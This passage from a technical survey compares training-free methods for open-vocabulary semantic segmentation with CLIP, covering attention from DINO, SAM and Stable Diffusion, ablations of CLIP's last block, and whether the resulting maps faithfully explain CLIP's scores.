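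*TraceCLIP* uses what each patch contributes to the class token as its first guess at which patches differ in class. With ViT-B/16, the patch with the highest contribution score lies inside the object's box in 65.7% of cases, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary patch outputs. *TraceCLIP* reports gains of 1.3 to 4.5 points over the strongest earlier training-free methods, but SC-CLIP may not be among them. On the five datasets without a background class, SC-CLIP's published scores with ViT-B/16 average 42.4 and *TraceCLIP*'s average 39.8, although the settings may differ.

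### Relations from DINO and Segment Anything

ProxyCLIP, which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the attention weights from another model, usually DINO. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of DINO's vectors for patches $i$ and $j$, and $\bar s$ the average over all pairs. In the formula that Lee and colleagues give, a constant cancels in the softmax, which leaves

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m:\,s_{im}\ge\beta\bar s}e^{\gamma s_{im}}}\quad\text{if } s_{ij}\ge\beta\bar s,\qquad a_{ij}=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

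The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold and $\gamma$ the sharpness. The rest of the last block works as in ClearCLIP.

Suppose a dog patch has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.8 with the other dog patch in the image, and 0.3 and 0.2 with two grass patches. An ordinary softmax would give the grass 34% of the weight. If $\bar s=0.575$, $\beta=1.2$ and $\gamma=3$, the threshold is 0.69, so the dog patches get 65% and 35% of the weight and the grass gets none.

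The threshold and scaling matter as much as the second model. When Lee and colleagues used DINO's similarities without the threshold or scaling, the average over eight datasets was 30.8, well below SCLIP's 38.2 under the same settings.

*Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention* also compared sources of attention within ProxyCLIP's code. MAE is a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

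| Source of the attention weights | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, query-key | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| CLIP, value-value | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| CLIP, key-key | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| CLIP, query-query | 38.7 | 35.5 |
| MAE | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Segment Anything | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| DINO | 42.3 | 42.9 |

Weights from DINO score 3.6 points higher than the best of CLIP's own last-layer weights with ViT-B/16, and 7.4 points higher with ViT-L/14. A second model isn't always better, though. With ViT-B/16, MAE does worse than query-query attention. DINO also uses a finer grid here, with patches 8 pixels wide instead of 16. A rerun of ProxyCLIP with 16-pixel DINO patches averaged 41.4, so the finer grid may account for about a point of the lead.

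In ProxyCLIP, the second model supplies only the weights for averaging patches. CLIP still supplies the value vectors being averaged, the projection into the shared space and the text vectors. DINO was trained without text, so it can group a dog's patches together but can't label them as a dog. If CLIP's value vectors for those patches point towards "sheep" on average, better grouping only makes the wrong label more uniform. The resulting map also may not explain CLIP's own score.

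*Harnessing Vision Foundation Models for High-Performance, Training-Free Open Vocabulary Segmentation* (Shi, Dong and Xu, 2024) combines CLIP, DINO and Segment Anything (SAM) in a method called Trident. Trident uses DINO's similarities to group patches within each window and SAM's to group them across the whole image. SAM's vectors alone link a frog's eye to other animals' eyes, while its attention weights link objects to their background, so Trident keeps the attention weight between two patches only if their vectors are also similar. Finally, it uses SAM to redraw the outlines of the regions that CLIP has labelled.

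CorrCLIP uses SAM's masks to block attention between objects. DINO's similarities set the attention weights within each mask, and every mask then takes the most common label among its pixels. SAM therefore affects both the grouping and the final labels, although the class names still come from CLIP.

### Attention across sliding windows

Dividing a large image into windows also makes patches harder to group, because patches in different windows can't attend to each other. Shi and colleagues found that ProxyCLIP's score on VOC without the background class fell from 79.7 to 70.0 when they enlarged the images from 336 to 688 pixels but kept the windows at 336. At the larger size, a window often contains only part of an object.

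In 2026, Lee and colleagues addressed this with GLA-CLIP, which gives every window the keys and values of all the windows. Patches still attended more to their own window, even when patches in an overlapping window showed the same spot. GLA-CLIP therefore replaces each query with the average of the most similar patches anywhere in the image. It also sharpens the attention when few patches are similar, which is typical of small objects. With all the other parts included, access to the other windows raises the average from 43.0 to 44.0. The method also works without DINO, adding 1.2 points to ClearCLIP and 1.6 to SCLIP.

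*OV-Stitcher* joins the queries, keys and values of all windows before the attention step in the final encoder block. It then uses the similarities between the resulting vectors, together with SAM 2's masks, to determine how to average CLIP's values. Joining the windows raises the average score over six datasets by 1.3 points for CorrCLIP and 1.0 for ProxyCLIP. *OV-Stitcher* also uses a language model to write about 15 descriptive phrases for each class, which alone adds 0.9 points to CorrCLIP.

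*Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) processes the whole image at once instead of in windows, and takes the patch relations from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It treats Stable Diffusion's self-attention as the probabilities of moving from one patch to another, and uses them to spread CLIP's scores for each class repeatedly between patches. The final map records how quickly each patch's score settles. Adding Stable Diffusion's attention to the rest of the method raises the average on four datasets from 19.6 to 40.8.

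### Current results

The table gives mIoU scores for training-free methods using OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Most scores come from the comparison in *OV-Stitcher*, published in April 2026. The CLIP Surgery and GEM scores come from reruns by Bai and colleagues, and the scores for feedback attention, GLA-CLIP and direct segmentation come from the papers that introduced them. The last column averages eight benchmarks, including the four shown. Image and window sizes differ between the papers.

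| Method | Other vision models | VOC21 | PASCAL Context, 59 classes | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | None | 18.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 13.6 |
| MaskCLIP | None | 43.4 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 11.9 | 30.3 |
| CLIP Surgery | None | 55.2 | 33.4 | 33.1 | 16.1 | 37.2 |
| CLIPtrase | None | 50.9 | 33.8 | 21.3 | 16.4 | 37.5 |
| ClearCLIP | None | 51.8 | 35.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 38.1 |
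| SCLIP | None | 59.1 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 38.2 |
| GEM | None | 58.7 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 16.9 | 39.3 |
| NACLIP | None | 58.9 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 17.4 | 39.4 |
| ResCLIP | None | 61.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 41.4 |
| ProxyCLIP | DINO | 61.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 20.2 | 42.3 |
| ProxyCLIP with feedback | DINO | 63.7 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 20.5 | 43.3 |
| SC-CLIP | None | 64.6 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 20.1 | 43.9 |
| ProxyCLIP with GLA-CLIP | DINO | 66.3 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
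| Trident | DINO, SAM | 67.1 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 21.9 | 45.8 |
| Direct segmentation | Stable Diffusion | 67.8 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 23.0 | 46.9 |
| CorrCLIP | DINO, SAM 2 | 72.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 48.7 |
| *OV-Stitcher* | DINO, SAM 2 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 24.7 | 50.7 |

The average for CLIPtrase is calculated from its eight scores, because the printed average of 32.7 doesn't match them.

SC-CLIP, which uses only CLIP, scores about as high as the methods that add DINO. Methods that use SAM or Stable Diffusion score clearly higher. Part of SAM's contribution comes from the vote within each mask, which doesn't involve attention. Without this vote, CorrCLIP falls to 46.8 and OV-Stitcher to 48.9.

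Most of these methods no longer perform worse with the larger encoder. When ViT-L/14 replaces ViT-B/16, SC-CLIP gains 1.3 points, CorrCLIP gains 1.9 and OV-Stitcher gains 0.9. These gains support the earlier suggestion that ViT-L/14's main weakness is its last-layer attention weights, not its value vectors.

That leaves errors in the value vectors. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that the vectors for a cat in a dark cage may be closer to "fence" than to "cat". CorrCLIPv2 therefore uses a vision model trained without text to find similar objects in a large collection of unlabelled images, then combines their CLIP features. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that it set new records on ten benchmarks, which puts it ahead of the methods in the table.

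## Which changes account for the gain

Many of the newer methods change several things at once, so it is hard to credit a gain to any one of them. Ablations of the last block separate the changes better. They also test whether poor localization arises because query-key attention makes the patches average the wrong content or because the residual connection outweighs good content.

### Crossing the two diagnoses

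Lan and colleagues ran ViT-B/16 with and without each remedy. The scores are average mIoU over five datasets without a background class.

| | Residual connection and feed-forward network kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key attention | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query attention | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Either change alone more than doubles the score. The new attention adds 14.7 points, and removing the two parts adds 15.0. Together they would reach 42.3 if the gains were fully additive, but they reach 37.5, so 4.8 points of the gains overlap. Whichever change is made second still adds about ten points.

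Neither diagnosis therefore explains most of the gain for this encoder. Lan and colleagues call the residual connection the primary source of the noise, but their ViT-B/16 results don't support a claim that strong.

Two other groups tested enough combinations of changes to repeat the comparison. Hajimiri and colleagues used NACLIP's key-key attention with its bonus for nearby patches, and averaged their results over eight datasets. Zohra and colleagues kept query-key attention but replaced the softmax with entmax, which sets the lowest weights to zero, and tested on PASCAL VOC. The last column is the sum of the separate gains minus the joint gain.

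| Ablation | Unmodified | New attention only | Parts removed only | Both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 37.5 | 4.8 |
| Hajimiri and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 13.6 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 4.6 |
| Zohra and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 13.4 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 5.5 |
| Zohra and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 6.5 | 12.6 | 34.0 | 37.4 | 2.8 |

The three ViT-B/16 rows agree closely, considering how much the attention and the datasets differ. In ViT-L/14, removing the two parts accounts for most of the gain. Query-query attention alone lowers that encoder's VOC score from 6.5 to 6.1. It helps once the parts are removed, scoring 7.8 points more than query-key attention over eight datasets in the rerun by *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*. The residual diagnosis fits ViT-L/14 much better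 than ViT-B/16.

All these experiments concern the last block. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) accepts that dropping that block's residual connection makes the patch outputs much finer. But it argues that repairs confined to the last block ignore patches already misaligned in the middle layers, and that these errors accumulate. SC-CLIP's and LHT-CLIP's gains from earlier layers support this. The crossed comparison divides up the rise from 12.6 to 37.5, but CLIP also loses some localization before the last block.

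### Why the two remedies overlap

Changing the attention also tends to weaken the residual $x_i$. The new attention averages fewer dissimilar vectors, so its output $o_i$ tends to be longer, and $x_i$ contributes a smaller share of the sum $x_i + o_i$. This has some of the same effect as removing $x_i$.

We can estimate the size of this effect from SCLIP, whose two softmaxes give each patch weights that sum to 2. In Lan and colleagues' reruns with the complete block, SCLIP averages 35.2, while plain query-query attention, whose weights sum to 1, averages 27.3. Without the residual connection and feed-forward network, the final normalization cancels the doubling, and SCLIP scores 37.0 and query-query attention 37.5. The two kinds of attention are thus about equally good, so nearly all of SCLIP's 7.9-point lead in the complete block must come from the doubled length.

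MaskCLIP does not shorten its outputs, because each patch attends only to itself. Removing the two parts raised its average only from 28.0 to 29.3. Lan and colleagues conclude that MaskCLIP's attention and value-value attention help ViT-B/16 mainly by outweighing the residual. The averages support this for MaskCLIP, which scores less than two points above the original attention's 27.6 when the parts are removed. The results on individual datasets, however, do not follow this pattern.

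### Less mixing or better mixing

A patch that attends only to itself receives no wrong content from other patches, but also no useful content from patches on the same object. Wang and colleagues tested whether locality is enough by comparing SCLIP with several crude ways of keeping attention local, leaving the rest of the last block unchanged. The row with unprojected tokens uses $\mathrm{softmax}_j(x_i\cdot x_j/\sqrt d)$, which compares the patches' input vectors without a query or key matrix.

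| Attention weights in the last block | VOC21 | PASCAL Context, 59 classes | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query-key | 18.8 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Query-key, sharpened (temperature 2 instead of 8) | 21.7 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| Query-key within a seven-patch window | 28.1 | 17.9 | 8.0 |
| Query-key within a five-patch window | 30.5 | 18.3 | 8.2 |
| Query-key within a three-patch window | 42.9 | 25.5 | 16.0 |
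| Each patch only itself (MaskCLIP) | 43.4 | 26.4 | 16.7 |
| Borrowed from layer 1 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 16.8 |
| Borrowed from layer 3 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 16.2 |
| Borrowed from layer 5 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| Borrowed from layer 7 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| Similarity of unprojected tokens | 57.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 |
| SCLIP | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |

Limiting attention to a tiny window, borrowing it from an early layer, and removing all mixing between patches give nearly the same scores, about 43 on VOC21. Early layers attend to small regions, which explains why borrowing from them works. Most of the benefit is gone by layer 7, roughly the depth where Shao and colleagues saw a few global patches begin to dominate.

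Locality alone seems to improve the score only up to a limit, and comparing patches by similarity raises it well above that limit. Going from the original weights to MaskCLIP accounts for 61% to 66% of SCLIP's total gain on the three datasets. Averaging over similar unprojected tokens adds another 29% to 35%, and using CLIP's own query and key matrices adds the last 4% to 6%.

Reduced mixing between patches does not, on its own, explain the largest share of the gain. NACLIP's "neighbourhood only" variant, which sets every similarity score to zero and keeps only the weak Gaussian bonus, still mixes patches widely. On a 14 × 14 grid with $\sigma=5$, a central patch gives about 7% of its weight to the three-by-three square centred on it, compared with 4.6% under completely even averaging.

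Despite its name, this variant mixes almost the whole window. It still scores 25.9 across Hajimiri and colleagues' eight datasets, against 13.6 for unmodified CLIP. On VOC21 it reaches 38.0, more than query-key attention restricted to a five-patch window. So global mixing is not harmful in itself, and the damage depends on which patches the query-key weights favour.

Almost even averaging can still produce a useful map, probably in part because of the sliding window. Hajimiri and colleagues run the encoder on overlapping windows of each image, so the average over one window describes what is in that window. The variant would then locate objects roughly by window, and most of the differences between patches would come from the residual.

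Zohra and colleagues tested the choice of patches more directly, on the original query-key attention of ViT-B/16. As controls for entmax, they deleted the same number of weights at random, or halved the softmax temperature to concentrate the weights on the best matches. The VOC scores were:

| Treatment of the query-key weights | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.44 |
| Random deletion | 13.38 |
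| Softmax at half the temperature | 19.41 |
| Entmax | 21.75 |

Deleting attention weights at random has no effect, so the gain from entmax depends on which weights it removes. Even with entmax, query-key attention scores far below ordinary query-query attention, which reaches 35.11 at the same resolution. Attending to low-scoring patches does some harm, but many of the high-scoring patches are also the wrong ones to attend to.

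### What the original mixing is good for

Comparing the attention weights after removing the residual connection and feed-forward network separates the effect of the attention from that of the residual. The query-key row in the next table comes from *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention*, whose average of 27.7 nearly matches Lan and colleagues' 27.6. The other rows come from Lan and colleagues.

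| Attention weights, both parts removed | VOC20 | PASCAL Context, 59 classes | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 76.1 | 21.5 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 10.7 | 27.7 |
| Each patch only itself | 61.4 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 29.3 |
| Query-query | 80.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 |

Isolating the patches, which stops the original mixing between them, lowers the score by 14.7 points on VOC20 but raises it by 2.9 to 8.8 points on the other four datasets. An average that includes VOC20 therefore understates the benefit of isolation. Averaged over the other four, isolation adds 5.7 points and query-query averaging adds another 5.4. For images with several classes, then, stopping the original mixing and averaging similar patches matter about equally.

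VOC20 is different because its images contain only one or two classes, so content from elsewhere in the image usually belongs to the right class. It also excludes background pixels, where the borrowed content would be wrong. Hajimiri and colleagues report that ViT-B/16 with both parts removed and the original attention in place scores 81.4 on VOC20, slightly more than the complete NACLIP at 79.7. On VOC21, the same dataset with the background class included, it scores only 37.5, while the complete NACLIP scores 58.9.

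The original attention thus seems to carry useful information about what is in the image while losing information about where it is. *TraceCLIP* found something similar with known object boxes. When it averaged the last block's value vectors inside a box, the closest text named the right category in 8.4% of cases, compared with 35.7% when it averaged the attention output computed with CLIP's original weights. Mixing the value vectors therefore helped identify the object, at least after averaging over the box.

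*TraceCLIP* also separates the effects of visual similarity and position in its segmentation ablation. It tests query-query attention and a gate whose weights fall with the length of the shortest path between patches on the grid. Each step between neighbouring patches has length 1, or up to 2 if the patches have confident, different preliminary labels. Across five datasets, reading the value vectors directly scores 26.3, the gate alone 30.1, query-query attention alone 37.5, and the two together 39.8. Favouring nearby patches of apparently the same class helps, but visual similarity helps about three times as much.

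Region retrieval also suggests that similarity-based averaging smooths the map. Zohra and colleagues averaged the patch vectors inside an object's box and used that average to pick the right caption from eleven that differ in one attribute, such as colour or material. Guessing would succeed 9.1% of the time.

| Patch vectors, ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels | Correct captions (%) |
|---|---|
| Query-key | 4.44 |
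| Query-query | 9.96 |
| Value-value | 18.43 |
| Value vectors without mixing | 19.02 |

CLIP's unmodified patches score below chance on this task. Value-value attention does no better here than unmixed value vectors, although it beats them by about eight points on VOC at the same resolution. The task already averages over the object, which may leave little for the attention to smooth.

The distinction between less mixing and better mixing may not apply to CLIP's ResNet version. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* found self-self attention unsuitable for that encoder. Each of its grid cells covers 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 16 × 16 in ViT-B/16, so an object has fewer similar cells to average.

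### Do CLIP's query and key weights matter?

If the benefit comes from comparing patches with one another, the comparison may not need CLIP's trained matrices. Wang and colleagues replaced them with random matrices and averaged the results over five trials. They also trained a matrix for each dataset on 64 labelled samples.

| Matrix used to compare patches | VOC21 | PASCAL Context, 59 classes | COCO-Stuff |
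|---|---|---|---|
| One random matrix | 57.1 | 32.4 | 20.6 |
| None | 57.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 |
| Sixteen random matrices | 58.1 | 32.7 | 21.2 |
| CLIP's query matrix | 58.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIP's key matrix | 58.4 | 33.1 | 21.8 |
| Both (SCLIP) | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Trained for the dataset | 60.4 | 34.7 | 22.6 |

The close match between a random matrix and none at all is less strange than it looks. If the entries of a matrix $R$ with $d$ rows are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, then

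$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Rx_i)\cdot(Rx_j)\big]=x_i\cdot x_j$$

A random projection preserves the similarity between two patches on average, and with hundreds of rows the deviations are usually small, so patches that were similar before the projection stay similar after it. The useful grouping must therefore already exist in the vectors that enter the last block.

CLIP's training is still relevant, because the eleven earlier blocks, the value and output projections and the text encoder all keep their trained weights. The result concerns only which values the last block averages, but it does make it harder to call the new attention weights CLIP's own, which matters if the map is meant to explain CLIP's score.

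Wang and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with Zohra and colleagues' results, where switching from key-key to value-value attention in a complete ViT-B/16 block raised the VOC score by 24 points. The choice of projection matters mainly when the attention output is added to the residual, which explains most of the conflict. When *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention* compared the three projections in a block without the residual connection and feed-forward network, the averages differed by at most 2.9 points with ViT-B/16, 0.3 with ViT-L/14 and 1.2 with the larger ViT-H/14.

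But Wang and colleagues kept the complete block and still found small differences. One possible reason is that their code kept both softmaxes in the single-matrix tests and used the same matrix in each, which would double the attention output. This is a guess, because their published formula has only one softmax, but the scores are consistent with it. With query-query attention in a complete block, Lan and colleagues got 24.9 on PASCAL Context, while Wang and colleagues report 33.5. Lan and colleagues' rerun of SCLIP, which does double the output, scored 33.0.

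If the guess is right, the random-matrix scores also include a benefit from doubling. They would still show that the choice of matrix makes little difference, but they would overstate how well self-self attention works without weakening the residual.

### The dispute over the feed-forward network

Li and colleagues left the feed-forward networks out of CLIP Surgery because these networks seemed to push features towards the wrong labels. Lan and colleagues found that removing only the last one makes little difference. These findings are compatible because the effect depends on the residual connection. Each cell of the table gives the mIoU before and after removing the last feed-forward network.

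| Ablation | Residual connection kept | Residual connection removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, query-query, ViT-B/16, five datasets | 27.3 → 25.9 | 33.7 → 37.5 |
| Zohra and colleagues, query-key, ViT-B/16, PASCAL Context | 8.1 → 8.5 | 16.5 → 21.3 |
| Zohra and colleagues, query-key, ViT-L/14, PASCAL Context | 3.9 → 4.4 | 5.7 → 21.2 |

With the residual in place, removing the network barely changes the scores. Even the 1.4-point drop in the top row comes mostly from VOC20, where the score falls by 5.6 points, while the other four datasets lose 0.4 on average. Without the residual, removing the network raises scores in every row, and in Lan and colleagues' test it does so on all five datasets.

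Lan and colleagues blame the unfamiliar input that the feed-forward network receives without the residual. A simpler factor, the relative lengths of the vectors, could also contribute. Suppose the residual has length 10 and the attention and feed-forward outputs each have length 2. A bad feed-forward output then changes the direction of the sum only a little, but it can change the direction a lot once the residual is removed, because the only other term is the equally long attention output.

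None of these ablations gives the network its usual input $x_i+o_i$ while leaving $x_i$ out of the final sum. That test could separate the two explanations. If the network still made localization worse, unfamiliar input could not be the whole reason.

CLIP Surgery's second path is closer to the case without a residual. It starts from the patches as they enter block 7, before the dominant channels have fully grown, and omits most of what the later blocks normally add. A feed-forward output therefore has more influence on this path than in the ordinary last block. Li and colleagues' ablation is still weak evidence, because the measured benefit is small and uncertain.

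The network can help when the block keeps the full residual, so it is not harmful in general. On VOC20, Lan and colleagues' query-query block with the residual scores 68.4 with the network and 62.8 without it. When the residual is removed, the block does better without the network, scoring 80.9 compared with 77.6.

There is little reason to keep the last feed-forward output once the residual is gone. In *TraceCLIP*'s box test on ViT-B/16, this output identified the right category in only 0.4% of cases, so by itself it holds almost no usable description of the object.

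### How far the evaluation moves the ranking

SCLIP's score on VOC21 depends more on the class names than on image size. It fell from 59.1 to 51.4 when Lan and colleagues reran it without renaming the classes. Their rerun also used larger images and windows, but Wang and colleagues had tested those settings and got 58.9, so image and window size explain about 0.2 of the 7.7-point drop. Most of the rest presumably comes from the class names, especially the use of several names for "background".

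This is enough to change the order of the methods:

| Method, ViT-B/16 | VOC21 | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SCLIP, its developers' class names | 59.1 | 38.2 |
| SCLIP, rerun without renaming | 51.4 | 36.0 |
| ClearCLIP, without renaming | 51.8 | 38.1 |

In the published scores, SCLIP is more than seven points ahead of ClearCLIP on VOC21 and level with it overall. When both use the same rules for naming classes, ClearCLIP is slightly ahead on VOC21 and two points ahead on average. The names matter less on datasets without a background class. For example, at the larger image size, SCLIP scores 34.3 on PASCAL Context in its developers' test and 33.0 in the rerun.

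Image settings can matter more than they do in that comparison. When Wang and colleagues varied them, SCLIP's VOC21 score ranged from 56.5 to 60.4. The highest score came from enlarging the images to 448 pixels while keeping 224-pixel windows, which takes about nine times as much computation as processing 224-pixel images.

Reruns also differ for reasons the papers don't explain. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention* lists ClearCLIP at 51.8 on VOC21 but reports 55.6 for its own test of query-query attention in ProxyCLIP's code, which should be nearly the same model. With ViT-L/14, SCLIP averages 23.6 over the five datasets without a background class in Lan and colleagues' rerun and 28.3 in the later one. ClearCLIP leads SCLIP by 10.9 points in the first rerun and 6.3 in the second.

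Differences of this size could reverse the order of SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP with ViT-B/16, because their averages are within about a point of one another. They don't cast doubt on the main result of the crossed comparison, because each group measured its combinations under one set of rules and found that either remedy adds around ten points or more to an unmodified ViT-B/16.

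## Whether the maps explain the original model: the two arguments

A map can locate the object and still reveal little about why CLIP gave the image its score. This matters less for segmentation, which only needs correct labels, and Lan and colleagues present ClearCLIP only as a way to adapt CLIP to segmentation. An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it highlights the parts of the image that determined the score. Li and colleagues say that CLIP Surgery explains the original model, but Zhao and colleagues object that its maps can highlight features the score doesn't depend on.

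### The claim to explain the original CLIP

Li and colleagues argue that CLIP Surgery's maps explain the original CLIP because the method copies all its weights from the official model, adds no layers and needs no training. Other methods get sensible heat maps through extra training, for example with bounding boxes, learned prompts or questions about images. Li and colleagues argue that these methods don't explain the original CLIP, because the added training, models or layers make it a different model. By this rule, their own earlier method, ECLIP, doesn't explain CLIP either, because it trains new projections.

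If researchers train a new layer on CLIP's patches using boxes drawn around dogs, and the map then finds dogs, the layer may have learned to do so from the boxes. Training-free methods freeze CLIP's weights and add none, so any link between a patch and the word "dog" must come from CLIP's own training. Researchers still use some outside information when they choose among designs by testing them on annotated images, but choosing between a few kinds of attention can't teach a model what a dog looks like.

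But two models with the same weights can behave very differently. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) changed the last attention layer of CLIP's image encoder from several heads to one and kept every weight. Accuracy on 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2 fell from 55.90% to 2.22%. Shared weights alone could hardly make an explanation of the single-head model an explanation of CLIP.

An explanation can still be valid if it uses new weights. LIME, a widely used method, explains a complicated model by training a simple one to imitate its outputs. Cui and Fan accept such substitutes if they behave enough like the original, but prefer not to change the model at all. Whether a map explains the original model therefore depends on how the map relates to the computation of the score.

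### The argument from algebra

The best support for Li and colleagues comes from how CLIP forms its image embedding. By the pooling identity behind MaskCLIP, the embedding is a weighted sum of projected value vectors. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) extends this kind of sum to every block of the vision transformer.

Because of the residual connections, the class token's final vector is its starting vector plus everything that the attention layers and feed-forward networks added to it. Each attention layer's addition is itself a sum over patches and heads. For patch $i$, adding up the terms over blocks $l$ and heads $h$ gives

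$$c_i=\sum_l\sum_h a_{0i}^{(l,h)}\,\tilde P\,W_o^{(l,h)}v_i^{(l,h)}$$

Here $a_{0i}^{(l,h)}$ is the weight that the class token gives to the patch, and $\tilde P$ combines CLIP's last projection with the scaling in the final normalization. That scaling depends on the image, but once CLIP has processed the image it is just a fixed set of numbers, so the sum is exact. Apart from constants, the dot product with a text is then

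$$F_I\cdot F_T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\cdot F_T+R_T$$

where $R_T$ collects the contributions of the feed-forward networks and of the class token itself.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much the parts of OpenCLIP models matter by replacing a part's direct addition to the image embedding with its average over many images. Doing this for all the feed-forward networks lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 70.22% to 67.04% with ViT-B/16, and from 75.25% to 74.12% with ViT-L/14. Doing it for the early attention layers also made little difference, but doing it for the last four reduced accuracy drastically. Most of what distinguishes one image embedding from another therefore comes directly from value vectors in the last four blocks.

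Bousselham and colleagues draw GEM's map from these same four blocks, and CLIP Surgery's map uses the last six. The result is also a better reason to leave the feed-forward networks out of the map than the cosines Li and colleagues used. If the networks add nearly the same thing to every image embedding, a map that omits their direct additions loses little.

On this argument, CLIP's score for "dog" is largely a sum of terms that come from individual patches, even though CLIP has no separate "dog" score for each patch. The value vectors therefore show what CLIP makes the score from. The argument applies only to the value vectors, so it does not cover everything in CLIP Surgery's second path, which also contains each patch's vector as it enters block 7. That vector is not a term of the image embedding.

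### Features that the score need not use

Zhao and colleagues group CLIP Surgery with MaskCLIP as methods that compare local image features with text. They object mainly that these methods only run the model forwards, so the highlighted features are "not necessarily used in the final prediction". They add that changing the architecture makes the explanation less interpretable, even with frozen weights.

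CLIP Surgery's two paths illustrate the first objection. The score comes from the original path and the map from the second. Sharpening the value-value softmax, starting the second path at another block or deleting that path would not change the score CLIP gives any image and text. CLIP Surgery's unchanged recognition accuracy is therefore no evidence that the second path works the way CLIP does.

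This separation leaves CLIP's score unchanged but makes the second path hard to test as a stand-in for CLIP. By Cui and Fan's standard, a stand-in should give nearly the same outputs as the original. The second path produces a map but no whole-image score to compare with CLIP's.

Another problem is that the self-self attention weights are a new calculation on CLIP's vectors. In the original model, the class token's weights come from comparing its query with the patches' keys, and the model never uses the similarity between two patches' queries or between their values. Random projections work almost as well in SCLIP, so the self-self weights are hardly a distinctive part of what CLIP learned.

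The objection applies equally to the unmodified map, so the repair didn't make a faithful map unfaithful. The patches' final outputs never enter CLIP's score, so an inverted map doesn't show that the score depended on the grass. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude from such maps that CLIP prefers the background to the object.

Zhao and colleagues are less convincing when they blame the lack of a backward pass. Gandelsman and colleagues compute $c_i\cdot F_T$ without gradients, and it is a term of the dot product by construction. The relevant difference is that the value map lacks the class token's attention weights.

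### What a patch contains and what it contributed

A single attention-pooling layer with one head shows what those weights change. The content of patch $i$, $m_i=\mathcal{F}(v_i)\cdot F_T$, is how well its projected value matches the text. The patch contributes $a_im_i$ to the score, where $a_i$ is the weight it received.

In a hypothetical photograph of a dog, one patch shows the dog's side and another shows its face. The side has a higher content for "dog" than the face (0.30 versus 0.20), but it gets 1% of the attention while the face gets 40%.

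| | Content | Attention weight | Contribution | Change in score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's side | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| Dog's face | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | −0.058 |
| All other patches | 0.05 each | 0.59 in total | 0.030 in total | +0.090 |

A content map is brightest on the dog's side, but its face contributes nearly 27 times as much. A reader who took this map as an explanation would pick the wrong patch, even though both patches show the dog and the map would score well on any measure of localization.

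The last column shows why a contribution isn't the final word either. If someone removes patch $i$ from the average, the remaining weights have to grow until they add up to 1 again. With $D=\sum_ia_im_i$ as the original score, here 0.1125, the score falls by

$$\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(m_i-D)$$

Removing a patch lowers the score only if the patch matches "dog" better than the weighted average. Patches below the average still contribute positively, but removing them raises the score. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires removing parts of the image and running CLIP again.

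*TraceCLIP* compares plain and attention-weighted value vectors, showing how large the difference is in CLIP itself. The first three rows come from its box test, and the last gives mIoU over five datasets.

| | Values, ViT-B/16 | Contributions, ViT-B/16 | Values, ViT-L/14 | Contributions, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for the box (%) | 8.4 | 43.1 | 7.4 | 47.1 |
| Brightest patch inside the box (%) | 21.8 | 65.7 | 26.4 | 68.9 |
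| Average inside minus outside | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.005 | 0.287 |
| Segmentation, average mIoU (%) | 26.3 | 25.6 | – | – |

The contributions locate objects far better but segment images slightly worse. With one head, the attention weight would multiply a patch's scores for all classes by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring class would stay the same. With several heads, the weights also change the balance between heads, but apparently not enough to help segmentation. Because the attention weights barely affect the segmentation score, a good score is almost no evidence about contribution.

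These results also weaken the argument from algebra. The value vectors are terms of the score, but without their weights they match the object's name no better inside the box than outside it. The class token's weighting selects both the useful patches and the useful heads, so weighting all the values equally can produce a map quite different from what CLIP used.

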